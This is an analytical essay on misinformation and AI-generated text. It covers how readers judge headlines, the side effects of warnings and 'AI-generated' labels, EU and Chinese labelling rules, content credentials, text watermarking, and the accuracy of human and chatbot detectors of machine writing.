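Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) gives a range of 1% to 5% for fake news in the narrow sense. In the same podcast, the psychologist Sander van der Linden says misleading health content makes up perhaps 20% or 30% of what people see in their feeds. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi reply to such worries in *Misinformation on Misinformation* that the internet is full of memes and entertainment, with rather little news, true or false. These claims can all be correct because they concern shares of different things.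 A reader of a national newspaper is well below the point of reversal, while a follower of health influencers may be above it. None of these figures is the share of machine-written text, much of which may be accurate.

Under this score, a reader who believed all 1,000 items would get 900, far more than the 555 she gets by being selective. Nobody recommends believing everything, partly because a single false item, such as a wrong dosage, can do great harm. Acerbi and colleagues answer that any harmful falsehood has a matching truth whose benefits are equally large, but that truth only helps a reader who comes across it in time.

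If everybody believed everything, more people would find it worthwhile to lie, and the share of false news would rise above 5%. Sperber and colleagues began with this argument. Acerbi and colleagues credit the low share to existing efforts against misinformation, which they want to keep, but they argue that extra effort would do more good if it went into building trust in reliable sources.

### What people make of headlines

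Pfänder and Altay gathered 67 publications in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. Participants told the two apart well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings, unweighted by study size, were 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so true news fell 0.40 short of a perfect rating and false news was 0.36 too high.

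Of the 42,074 people whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards belief. The lean varied greatly with a story's politics. People distinguished true from false about equally well whichever side a story favoured, but they were too sceptical of stories that favoured their opponents and showed no clear lean on stories that favoured their own side.

Even a slight lean toward distrust matters if most news is true. In the example with 1,000 items, the reader rejects 380 reliable items and believes 15 false ones.

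However, whether people lean towards doubt or belief seems to depend on which headlines researchers choose. Most studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites, whose staff select the claims they investigate. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had people judge them soon afterwards. The 10,170 Americans in those studies were worse at telling true from false, and they leaned towards believing too much. Fresh, unselected headlines are closer to what people read every day. Pfänder and Altay also note that asking people to judge accuracy may make them more attentive than they are when browsing. They therefore have strong evidence that people can recognise blatant fakes, but much weaker evidence that people are too sceptical.

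### When warnings lower belief in everything

Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach the tricks used to spread misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart, but they called more items of both kinds false, a change in response bias. Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in accurate information as well as false information.

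Suppose a lesson lowers acceptance of false news by ten percentage points and of true news by only two. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the lesson looks like a success. But among 1,000 items of which 50 are false, the reader avoids 5 false beliefs and loses 19 true ones. On the score that Acerbi and colleagues use, a lesson breaks even with this mix of news if it lowers belief in false news 19 times as much as belief in true news. If a fifth of the items are false, four times as much is enough.

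This side effect is avoidable. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) found in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* that specific tips on spotting AI-generated images made people better at recognising visual misinformation. In the German trial, learning to search for evidence about a claim raised trust in trustworthy sources. Acerbi and colleagues cite another experiment in which tips on verifying information made people accept more science news from unfamiliar but reliable outlets.

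Warning readers to look out for machine-written text could do more damage than a general warning. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants recognized accurate AI-written health text as machine-written 69.7% of the time, compared with 48.5% for pseudoscience. A reader who skipped everything she thought was machine-written would still have read 30% of the accurate text and 52% of the pseudoscience, which is worse than choosing at random. The researchers suggest that people associate precise, evidence-based language with machines, while pseudoscience sounds chattier. The result may depend on how those texts were worded, but it shows that readers can be more suspicious of accurate text than of pseudoscience.

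Constant suspicion also takes effort. Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at UC Davis, says that "seeing is believing" used to save people from questioning every picture. She says they now have to be sceptical by default, which she calls "so inefficient". Someone who sees 200 pictures a day and questions each for ten seconds spends more than half an hour on it. Shen and her co-authors analysed over 28,000 AI-generated images from Instagram and found that even the most lifelike ones departed from reality in recognisable ways, such as impossible bodies or settings. They did not measure how much effort constant scepticism takes, so the inefficiency is her argument and not a finding. She compares bad content to pollution in a reservoir and wants platforms and governments to deal with it, but she does not conclude that people can relax.

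### When the cues cost nothing

The main objection to relying on people's existing vigilance is that it evolved for speakers whom listeners could know and hold to account. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts Mercier's account of how people judge one another but argues that it doesn't carry over to language models, because the cues people rely on are no longer reliable. A person who is often confident and wrong damages her reputation, so confidence is some evidence that a speaker is right. But developers train models to produce what readers like, including fluent, confident answers, so a model sounds this way whether or not it is right. Zhang and colleagues use the term "fluency trap" for the resulting mistake of trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to produce.

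If the source offers no useful cues, readers have to judge the content, which requires knowing something about the subject. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks a model why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of its energy turns into heat and sound when it hits the floor. If the model's answer is that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy never disappears will object. But the answer might instead be that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work as the ball rises and so dissipates a little of its energy. This explanation cites a real theorem but is wrong, because the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. The student may sense that something doesn't fit and still accept the explanation because it sounds technical.

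Kubsch thinks she should leave the question open or take it to someone who can check. He acknowledges that researchers have yet to measure this kind of vigilance when a model is confidently wrong. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no reliable difference in how legitimate 154 people considered human-written and machine-written news, but that doesn't show that they believed more falsehoods.

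Mercier had already answered some of these worries in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The internet contained far more articles than anyone could read before language models existed, so another thousand on the same subject will mostly go unread. The difficulty of getting people's attention limits propagandists much more than the effort of writing does. When a claim is plausible, people judge it mainly by its source, such as a newspaper or a colleague they trust, and the amount of junk elsewhere doesn't change that. If models make writing more engaging, reliable outlets can use them too, and their improvements will matter more because people see far more news from reliable outlets than from unreliable ones.

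The point about attention is convincing for propaganda that someone has to push at an audience. It is weaker when readers search for an answer, as a parent might about a rash, because they have already decided to read something. Such searches often turn up mostly machine-written sites, as He and Govindan found with how-to queries.

Relying on familiar sources is a quick filter, much like the reputation heuristic that people used in focus groups before chatbots existed. So the defenders are arguing that readers already have a good filter. It works well on subjects where they know whom to trust. But a reader with questions about an unfamiliar illness may not know of a source she trusts, and a chatbot that cites no references leaves her nobody to look up.

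The interviewer suggested that people would learn to ignore polished writing once anyone could produce it. Mercier replied that skilled writers could already make a misleading case persuasive by choosing their evidence, and that language models would probably make this easier. Learning to ignore polish would protect readers from slick falsehoods but also make them doubt more of what is true, which is the problem the defenders worry about.

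Mercier also said that his argument fails if the journalists and others who select information for the public become unreliable, because then "everything stops working." He didn't expect language models to cause this, since reporters still have to talk to people and check their sources, though he admitted knowing little about the models. Some governments already try to cause such a breakdown by spreading so much conflicting material that citizens stop believing anyone. Mercier thinks the tactic works only where trust is low to begin with.

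## Leave the filtering to institutions, labels and software

Mercier's reassurance depends on journalists and others who select information. Some people would leave more of the filtering to them, with labels and software to help, because readers are short of time. This also saves effort, because one check can serve many readers. If an editor spends an hour verifying an article that 10,000 people read, the check takes about a third of a second per reader.

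Readers seem worse at telling true news from false when they are hurried. For *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips sent 110 people news headlines on their phones for two weeks. Some headlines were genuine or paraphrased, and a language model had inserted false information into the others. The researchers sometimes limited reading time to seven seconds, but never limited the time for judging. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated true headlines 1.09 points higher than false ones without the limit and 0.82 points higher with it, mainly because false headlines seemed more believable under the limit. Puebla and colleagues found no such harm from distraction, but the people in their study could take their time.

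### Gates that relied on effort

The effort of writing used to filter submissions without institutions having to do anything. People wrote a long letter to complain or apply for a grant only if it mattered to them. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission that worked this way, including letters to elected officials, insurance claims and patent applications. Institutions now receive more submissions and can infer less from each one. If he is right, they have to find another way to select among them.

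Some of his best evidence comes from Cui, Dias and Ye's analysis of 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI were 51% more likely to hear back from an employer. But the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 51%. Using AI helped each applicant, but its widespread use made the letters less informative. Employers turned instead to work history, which is harder to fake but which capable newcomers lack.

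Email is the obvious precedent for leaving filtering to software, since few people sort their own spam. Narayanan cites research that models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025. Academic journals rely on people instead. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, mainly because of machine-written text of lower quality. Editors reject most machine-written papers without sending them to reviewers, so the filtering still works, but somebody has to look at each paper first. Over 30% of the reviews also show some AI involvement, so the journal can't assume its reviewers do all the judging themselves.

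*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investing, uses a theoretical model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether it helps non-experts or experts more. For example, investors might score experts' pitches at 7 out of 10 on average and other people's at 4. If AI raises these averages to 8 and 7, investors will find it much harder to tell experts from non-experts. But if experts know better what to ask for, and the averages rise to 9 and 4.5, investors will find it easier.

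Other organisations will have to spend money or staff time on a new filter. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* describes teaching fellowships whose staff used essays to choose candidates for in-person interviews. Essays were supposed to show motivation as well as ability, because they took so long to write. The organisation could interview more people instead, but that would take up the staff time the essays were meant to save. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that people tend to invent new gatekeeping institutions when it becomes easy to look credible. That may be true over decades, but it does little to help an editor who has to choose among this month's submissions.

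### What readers can infer from a label

An "AI-generated" label describes where a text came from, not whether it is accurate. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) write in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that a source label supplies a category, not evidence. Publishers usually know how they made a text, so labelling it seems like an easy way to share the work of filtering. But by Bayes' theorem, the label should lower a reader's belief in a claim only if false claims are more likely to carry it than true ones.

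In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate to people, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that they linked this effect to an assumption that AI had done all the work. In signal detection terms, such a label changes response bias without improving discrimination between true and false headlines.

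The effect of labels may be small. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who read an article on universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but had no reliable effect on their support for it or on their general worry about misinformation.

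The label lowered perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the effect may be smaller now that many more people use it.

Labels can also hurt the person who discloses. Across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which LeeYouk summarises, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. This gives writers a reason not to disclose. If careful writers admit to using a model and careless ones don't, readers will treat the label as a warning even though it appears on the more trustworthy texts.

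Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no notice, some had one line about the use of AI, and the rest had a paragraph describing what the AI had done, with a statement that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed notice lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, though about two-thirds said they preferred it.

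Readers could also spend a token to see the source behind an article. They did so most often after a detailed notice, less often after a one-line notice, and least often after none. Advocates of lateral reading would count that as a success, but a publisher who loses subscribers may not. The sample was small, and the detailed notice was longer and easier to spot than the one-line notice, so its length may explain part of the difference.

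### What readers infer from a missing label

Putting warning labels on only some posts also makes the others seem more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even after people have had the labelling policy explained to them.

Labels for AI-generated images can mislead in a similar way. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk also summarises, found that labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images. But people also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and they doubted true claims illustrated with labelled ones. People were treating the picture's origin as a test of the claim.

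A missing label would be more informative if platforms applied labels consistently. LeeYouk cites an audit in which researchers uploaded content with standard AI markers to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of it. If a third of all posts were machine-made and platforms labelled 61% of those, about one in six unlabelled posts would be machine-made. Only 33% of deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk contexts had a label. At that rate, about one in four unlabelled posts would be machine-made.

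Labels might do less harm if they were everywhere. In an experiment that Mitrevska and colleagues describe, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and were told that AI had written some or all of them. They trusted the "AI" profiles less only when they believed the set mixed human and machine writing, as much of the web does. Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues called this the Replicant Effect. It may not apply to news, though, since the British participants became more doubtful after reading a single article, with no others to compare it to.

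### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires two kinds of marking, described in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that supply generative AI must mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. People and organisations that use generative AI to publish deepfakes, or to inform the public about matters of public interest, must add a label that readers can see. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and a grace period for AI systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

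Companies that fail to mark AI output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). In July, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI but did not change the substance of the transparency duties (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The EU is still drafting common technical standards for the marks, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

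China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden labels.

Europe's labelling duty covers only machine-written text that nobody has reviewed or taken editorial control of, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) explains, so Europeans will see fewer labels than they might expect. A newspaper can publish a model's article without a label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility. This rule is sensible for readers who mainly want someone to answer for the text, but it won't help those who want to know whether a person wrote it.

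The exemption also depends on how carefully editors check. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* points out that organisations use AI so that they need fewer people, which conflicts with having a person examine everything. Editors may also not know what they are approving. AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, in which 95.3% wanted AI-generated content flagged to readers but 63.5% said their publication couldn't reliably check for unauthorised AI use.

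### Signed records for files

A label is only as reliable as whoever applied it. Content credentials are harder to forge. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and work roughly like this for a photograph:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anything in the picture changed.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and statements about the picture, such as when and with what device someone took it.
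3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority shows who holds the key.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file. If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a record of the changes and signs that too.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If either check fails, someone has altered the picture or its record.

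Anyone can look up these records with a public inspection tool, as the Australian research centre ADM+S explains. A valid record proves that the holder of the key signed these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true or that the picture shows what its caption claims. A real photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as yesterday's flood, though a viewer who opens the record may notice the date.

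A missing record proves even less. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, and the audit found that platforms commonly strip AI markers from uploads. Honest photographers with old cameras have no record to attach. Content credentials therefore help people prove where a picture came from but do little to expose anyone hiding its origin.

### Why plain text is harder

When a reader copies three paragraphs from a website into an email, only the text carries over. A publisher can sign a PDF, but the signature is attached to the file, so anyone who copies sentences out of it leaves the signature behind. Correcting even a comma in the file would also invalidate the signature.

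AI companies are therefore putting the mark into the choice of words. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that a model often has several plausible options for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A watermarking system nudges the choice to leave a pattern that software can detect. In a simple version, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. A writer who doesn't know the rule will pick from the favoured group about half the time. Suppose the model picks from it 65% of the time.

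| Text | Favoured tokens | Chance of at least as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as the model wrote them | 130 | less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | about 1 in 50 |
| 20 tokens | 13 | about 1 in 8 |

Real systems are more elaborate, but they also have difficulty with short or heavily edited text. Critics worry that the nudges make the model's writing worse because they affect which words it picks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, for which the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

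Anthropic now watermarks text from every Claude model it has launched since 2 August. Readers can't see the mark, and users can't turn it off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. To benefit, a reader needs a website or program that checks for the mark and shows her the result.

Even then, a reader could easily misread the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear when someone has used Claude only to proofread or translate their own writing. Gizmodo's *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* notes that developers quickly found ways around it. The mark may therefore appear on a guide to storing insulin because the nurse who wrote it had Claude correct her English, and be missing from websites that someone filled with machine-written text for advertising money.

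### Showing the evidence instead of the origin

Zhang and colleagues think software should show readers what supports a text instead of who or what wrote it. They propose Provenance Density, a score from 0 to 1 shown beside the text, with a count such as "5/5 claims verified" and a list of sources.

In a test of the display, 81 people rated true summaries and fluent, fabricated ones from 0 to 10. Some summaries included the display, and others carried a "Made with AI" banner.

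| What readers saw | Average rating of fabrications | Average rating of true summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Provenance Density | 3.93 | 8.08 |

When people saw the score, they rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than false ones, a gap of 1.82 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true summary would be higher than one of a false summary about 90% of the time. But the researchers had set the display by hand, so it was always right. The experiment shows that people will follow a perfect signal, but not what they would do with one that is sometimes wrong.

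The topics also differed between conditions. Everyone who saw a fabrication with the new display read about matcha tea, while the true summaries shown with it were about silk and quantum computing. This makes the exact size of the gap uncertain and the banner hard to judge, since people rated true summaries higher with the banner than without it, contrary to most research on labels.

To calculate a real score, the software splits a text into separate claims and searches the web for each one. Every source it finds gets a weight:

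*w* = reputation × (share of the claim's key words that appear in the search result)³.

Reputation is 1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news organisations, 0.1 for Reddit, Medium and similar platforms, and 0.5 for everything else. Cubing the share of matching words means that a source with half of them counts for only an eighth as much. If *S* is the total weight of the sources for one claim, the score for the whole text is

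*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh(Σ*S*¹·² / 5),

where Σ adds up the claims and tanh keeps the result below 1. *P* is a penalty for inconsistency. The software has the model answer the same question five times and calculates what share of the pairs of answers contradict each other.

A text with five claims and no penalty scores 0.76 if one government page fully matches each claim, 0.41 if the matching pages are on small independent sites, and 0.06 if they are on Medium. So the hydrologist with the new blog would do badly here too. Another weakness of the formula is that unsupported claims don't lower the score. Someone could add five invented claims to the first text and it would still score 0.76.

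Zhang and colleagues audited the software on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They measured each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | AUC, all 200 answers | AUC, 50 answers on recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence density alone | 0.47 | 0.28 |
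| Consistency alone | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Both combined | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Evidence density was useless by itself. The researchers explain that many pages can support a popular misconception. The software also looks for a claim's capitalised words in the search results without checking whether the page agrees with the claim, so a page that debunks a myth can count as support for it.

Consistency did better, but the striking figure for recent events rests on only three wrong answers. It is also of limited use on the open web because it relies on asking the same question five times, which a reader can do with a chatbot but not with an article. The whole check was also slow, taking 17 to 26 seconds per answer, and its score barely beat chance.

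### When the assistant is wrong

A reader could also ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. In an experiment that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, people saw ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't reliably make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

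Today's models are far more capable, so the error rates from that experiment are out of date, but people's reactions may have changed less. Zhang and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and worry that readers will scan for a green bar instead of reading the text. They suggest that software should occasionally make people verify something by hand. As assistants improve, readers will have fewer reasons to check them and less practice at doing so, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

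### Who checks the filter?

Someone has to decide what the software blocks and which sources count as trustworthy. In the audit of Provenance Density, another language model decided which answers were wrong, and it had no reference answers for the questions on recent events. The NESS (2026), the site of the New England Skeptical Society, calls for technology to detect, label and filter machine-written content, but its biggest concern is that governments will use AI to control what people see. It adds that large companies could do the same to influence customers or promote their political views.

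*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a more basic objection from the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who argue that the design of AI systems is incompatible with institutions such as universities and a free press. If they are right, an institution that relies on AI to cope with machine-written submissions will weaken itself further. That seems too sweeping a claim about spam filters, which leave important decisions to people. It is a more serious worry for a journal whose reviewers base their opinion of a paper on a model's output.

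Outsiders can check some of this without help from the filter's owner, as the researchers did when they uploaded marked content to four platforms and counted the labels. Good material that a filter has rejected is harder to find, because nobody sees it. Email programs keep rejected messages in a spam folder, where users can look for mistakes. A journal could send its reviewers a random sample of the papers it would otherwise reject at once. If 2 out of 50 deserved publication, the editors could estimate that they were losing 40 good papers in every 1,000 such rejections, although with so small a sample the true number might be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

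## Can readers tell, and would it help if they could?

Readers, editors and software all filter partly by guessing whether a machine wrote a text. That works only if they can recognise machine-written text and if such text is worse than what people write. Suppose a reader flags some texts as machine-written and, apart from chance, her flags depend only on who wrote them. The share of poor texts among those she flags will then exceed the share among the rest by

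[*P*(machine | flagged) − *P*(machine | not flagged)] × [*P*(poor | machine) − *P*(poor | human)].

The reader gains nothing by skipping the texts she flags if she can't detect machine writing (the left-hand bracket is zero) or if machine writing is no worse than human writing (the right-hand bracket is zero).

### Most people are close to guessing

Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published the best-known test of detection in 2023. In six experiments, about 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or an AI model had written professional, hospitality and dating profiles. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), they were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, attribute part of this failure to misleading cues such as grammar.

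Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report a similar result for news. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated each item on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of text. But about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because it says everyone judged at least five items, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

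*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, provides better evidence. The studies gave 24 estimates of how accurately people could tell AI text from human text, and only two were clearly above 50%. Readers of Hungarian stories correctly identified whether the author was a human or an AI in 66% of cases. In a small study of conversations, people were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% if they didn't.

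The review may understate how well people recognise machine-written text, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each had judged. Two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised machine-written statements 97% and 99% of the time, but with only two raters this method gives a range from about 33% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as clearly above chance. Average accuracy across application statements, essays and manuscripts was 58%, so typical readers seem to do slightly better than chance on such texts.

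Readers do no better when a model has only polished a person's draft. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users real posts from before 2020 and versions that a model had refined. Participants judged authorship correctly 49% of the time, and when unsure, they tended to assume a person had written the post.

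### What experienced users notice

Some people are much better at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave nine people 60 articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o under the same headlines.

| Readers | Machine-written articles they caught | Human-written articles they wrongly flagged |
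|---|---|---|
| Four who didn't use models for writing | 57% | 52% |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% |

Across five such experiments covering 300 articles, a majority vote of the five experienced users was wrong only once. They had received no training and no feedback on their answers.

Both groups were confident in their judgments, but they looked at different things. The inexperienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also thought that people write more grammatically than models do, when the opposite is true. They attributed anything in a neutral tone to a machine, so they mistook many journalists' writing for a machine's.

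Expertise in a subject doesn't make up for not knowing how models write. Many of the raters in Ramos's review were surgeons, lecturers or therapists judging texts from their own field, and most did little better than chance. When Shulman and colleagues asked people to judge health advice about diabetes and back pain, neither living with the condition nor training in what to look for reliably helped them recognise machine-written advice.

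It is less clear how many frequent users could match the five in the experiment, because the researchers found one person who was excellent at detecting AI text and then looked for four more with a similar background. Their skill also depended partly on which model wrote the article. One of them, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote when instructed to sound human.

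These readers also took longer than a quick filter would. They earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so they spent four to eight minutes on each one, including writing an explanation. Most people could read the whole article in that time, since none was longer than 1,000 words. The experiment doesn't show how well the same people would do at a glance.

### Chatbots as detectors

Software can read the whole text on a reader's behalf. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply asked leading chatbots' models who had written each of 36,427 documents, without giving them any tools or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. (One of the researchers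 works for Pangram.)

General-purpose models have become good at this very recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The check costs less than three cents a document with GPT-6.1 Sol, but a reader who has to paste in every article herself won't do it often.

Detection seems to be less reliable on recent news. In a test on 1,000 articles published after the models' release, the models flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Some of these flags may be correct, because Pangram could have missed text from new models. Accuracy was also lower, at 79% for Gemini 4 Carbon, on texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the words. That figure partly reflects how the test defined machine-written text, which included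 some texts in which a model had changed only about 2% of the words.

Free detectors can be much worse. The one He and Govindan used missed every site from a new website builder. They improved a weak detector's results by judging each site on many pages instead of one. Their classifier missed up to 15% of the machine-written test sites when it used one page per site, but at most 1.5% when it used 15. A reader deciding whether to keep a newsletter subscription can do something similar, because she has seen many issues.

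### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate flag can usually be wrong if machine-written texts are rare. Let *p* be the share of texts that are machine-written, *t* the share of these that someone flags, and *e* the share of human-written texts that they flag by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged text is machine-written is

*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*e*].

Ramos lists a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones, so *t* is 0.57 and *e* is 0.36. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 35% of new websites were machine-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. If we use that figure for *p*, 350 of 1,000 texts would be machine-written, and the lecturers would flag about 200 of them, along with 234 of the 650 human-written texts. Only 46% of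 the flagged texts would be machine-written, so someone accused on this basis would more likely than not be innocent.

The result is far worse on government and university sites, where the Pew Research Center found signs of AI on only about 1% of pages. Among 1,000 such pages, the lecturers would flag about 6 of the 10 machine-written ones and 356 of the others, so fewer than 2% of their flags would be correct.

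The table repeats the calculation for the experienced users and for software. The last two rows combine Gemini's detection rate with a higher assumed rate of false alarms, as in the test on recent news.

| Who does the flagging | Catches | False alarms | Flags that are correct if 35% of texts are machine-written | Flags that are correct if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 46% | 1.6% |
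| Experienced users of models | 93% | 3.3% | 94% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| The same, with more false alarms | 97% | 0.5% | 99% | 66% |
| The same, with many more | 97% | 5% | 91% | 16% |

When machine-written text is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of machine texts caught. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, five out of six flags on a government site would be wrong. The 0.01% figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be about 0.06%, which would make 94% of flags correct at the lower base rate instead of 99%.

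A reader as accurate as the lecturers would do better to ignore her hunches on sites where machine writing is rare. If she skipped every government page that sounded machine-written, she would miss more than 60 human-written pages for each machine-written one she avoided.

### Telltale signs go out of date

Most readers who look for machine writing rely on a few features they have heard about. Bestvater and colleagues counted some of these on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over the first half of each year.

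| Feature | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Stock words such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Oxford commas (before the "and" in a list) | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |

The stock words more than doubled in frequency within a year and then levelled off. Em dashes barely changed until 2025 and then became much more common. Someone who learned in 2023 to watch for "delve" would have had no reason to suspect a dash. These figures are averages over all pages, so they can't show how much of the change comes from models and how much from people who have picked up the style.

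A single feature reveals little about whether a machine wrote a text. Even in 2026 there was only about one em dash per 900 words, and plenty of people use one that often. Pew's list of stock words also includes "key", "significant" and "essential", which appear in almost any report. Wikipedia's editors rightly warn that no sign on their list is proof.

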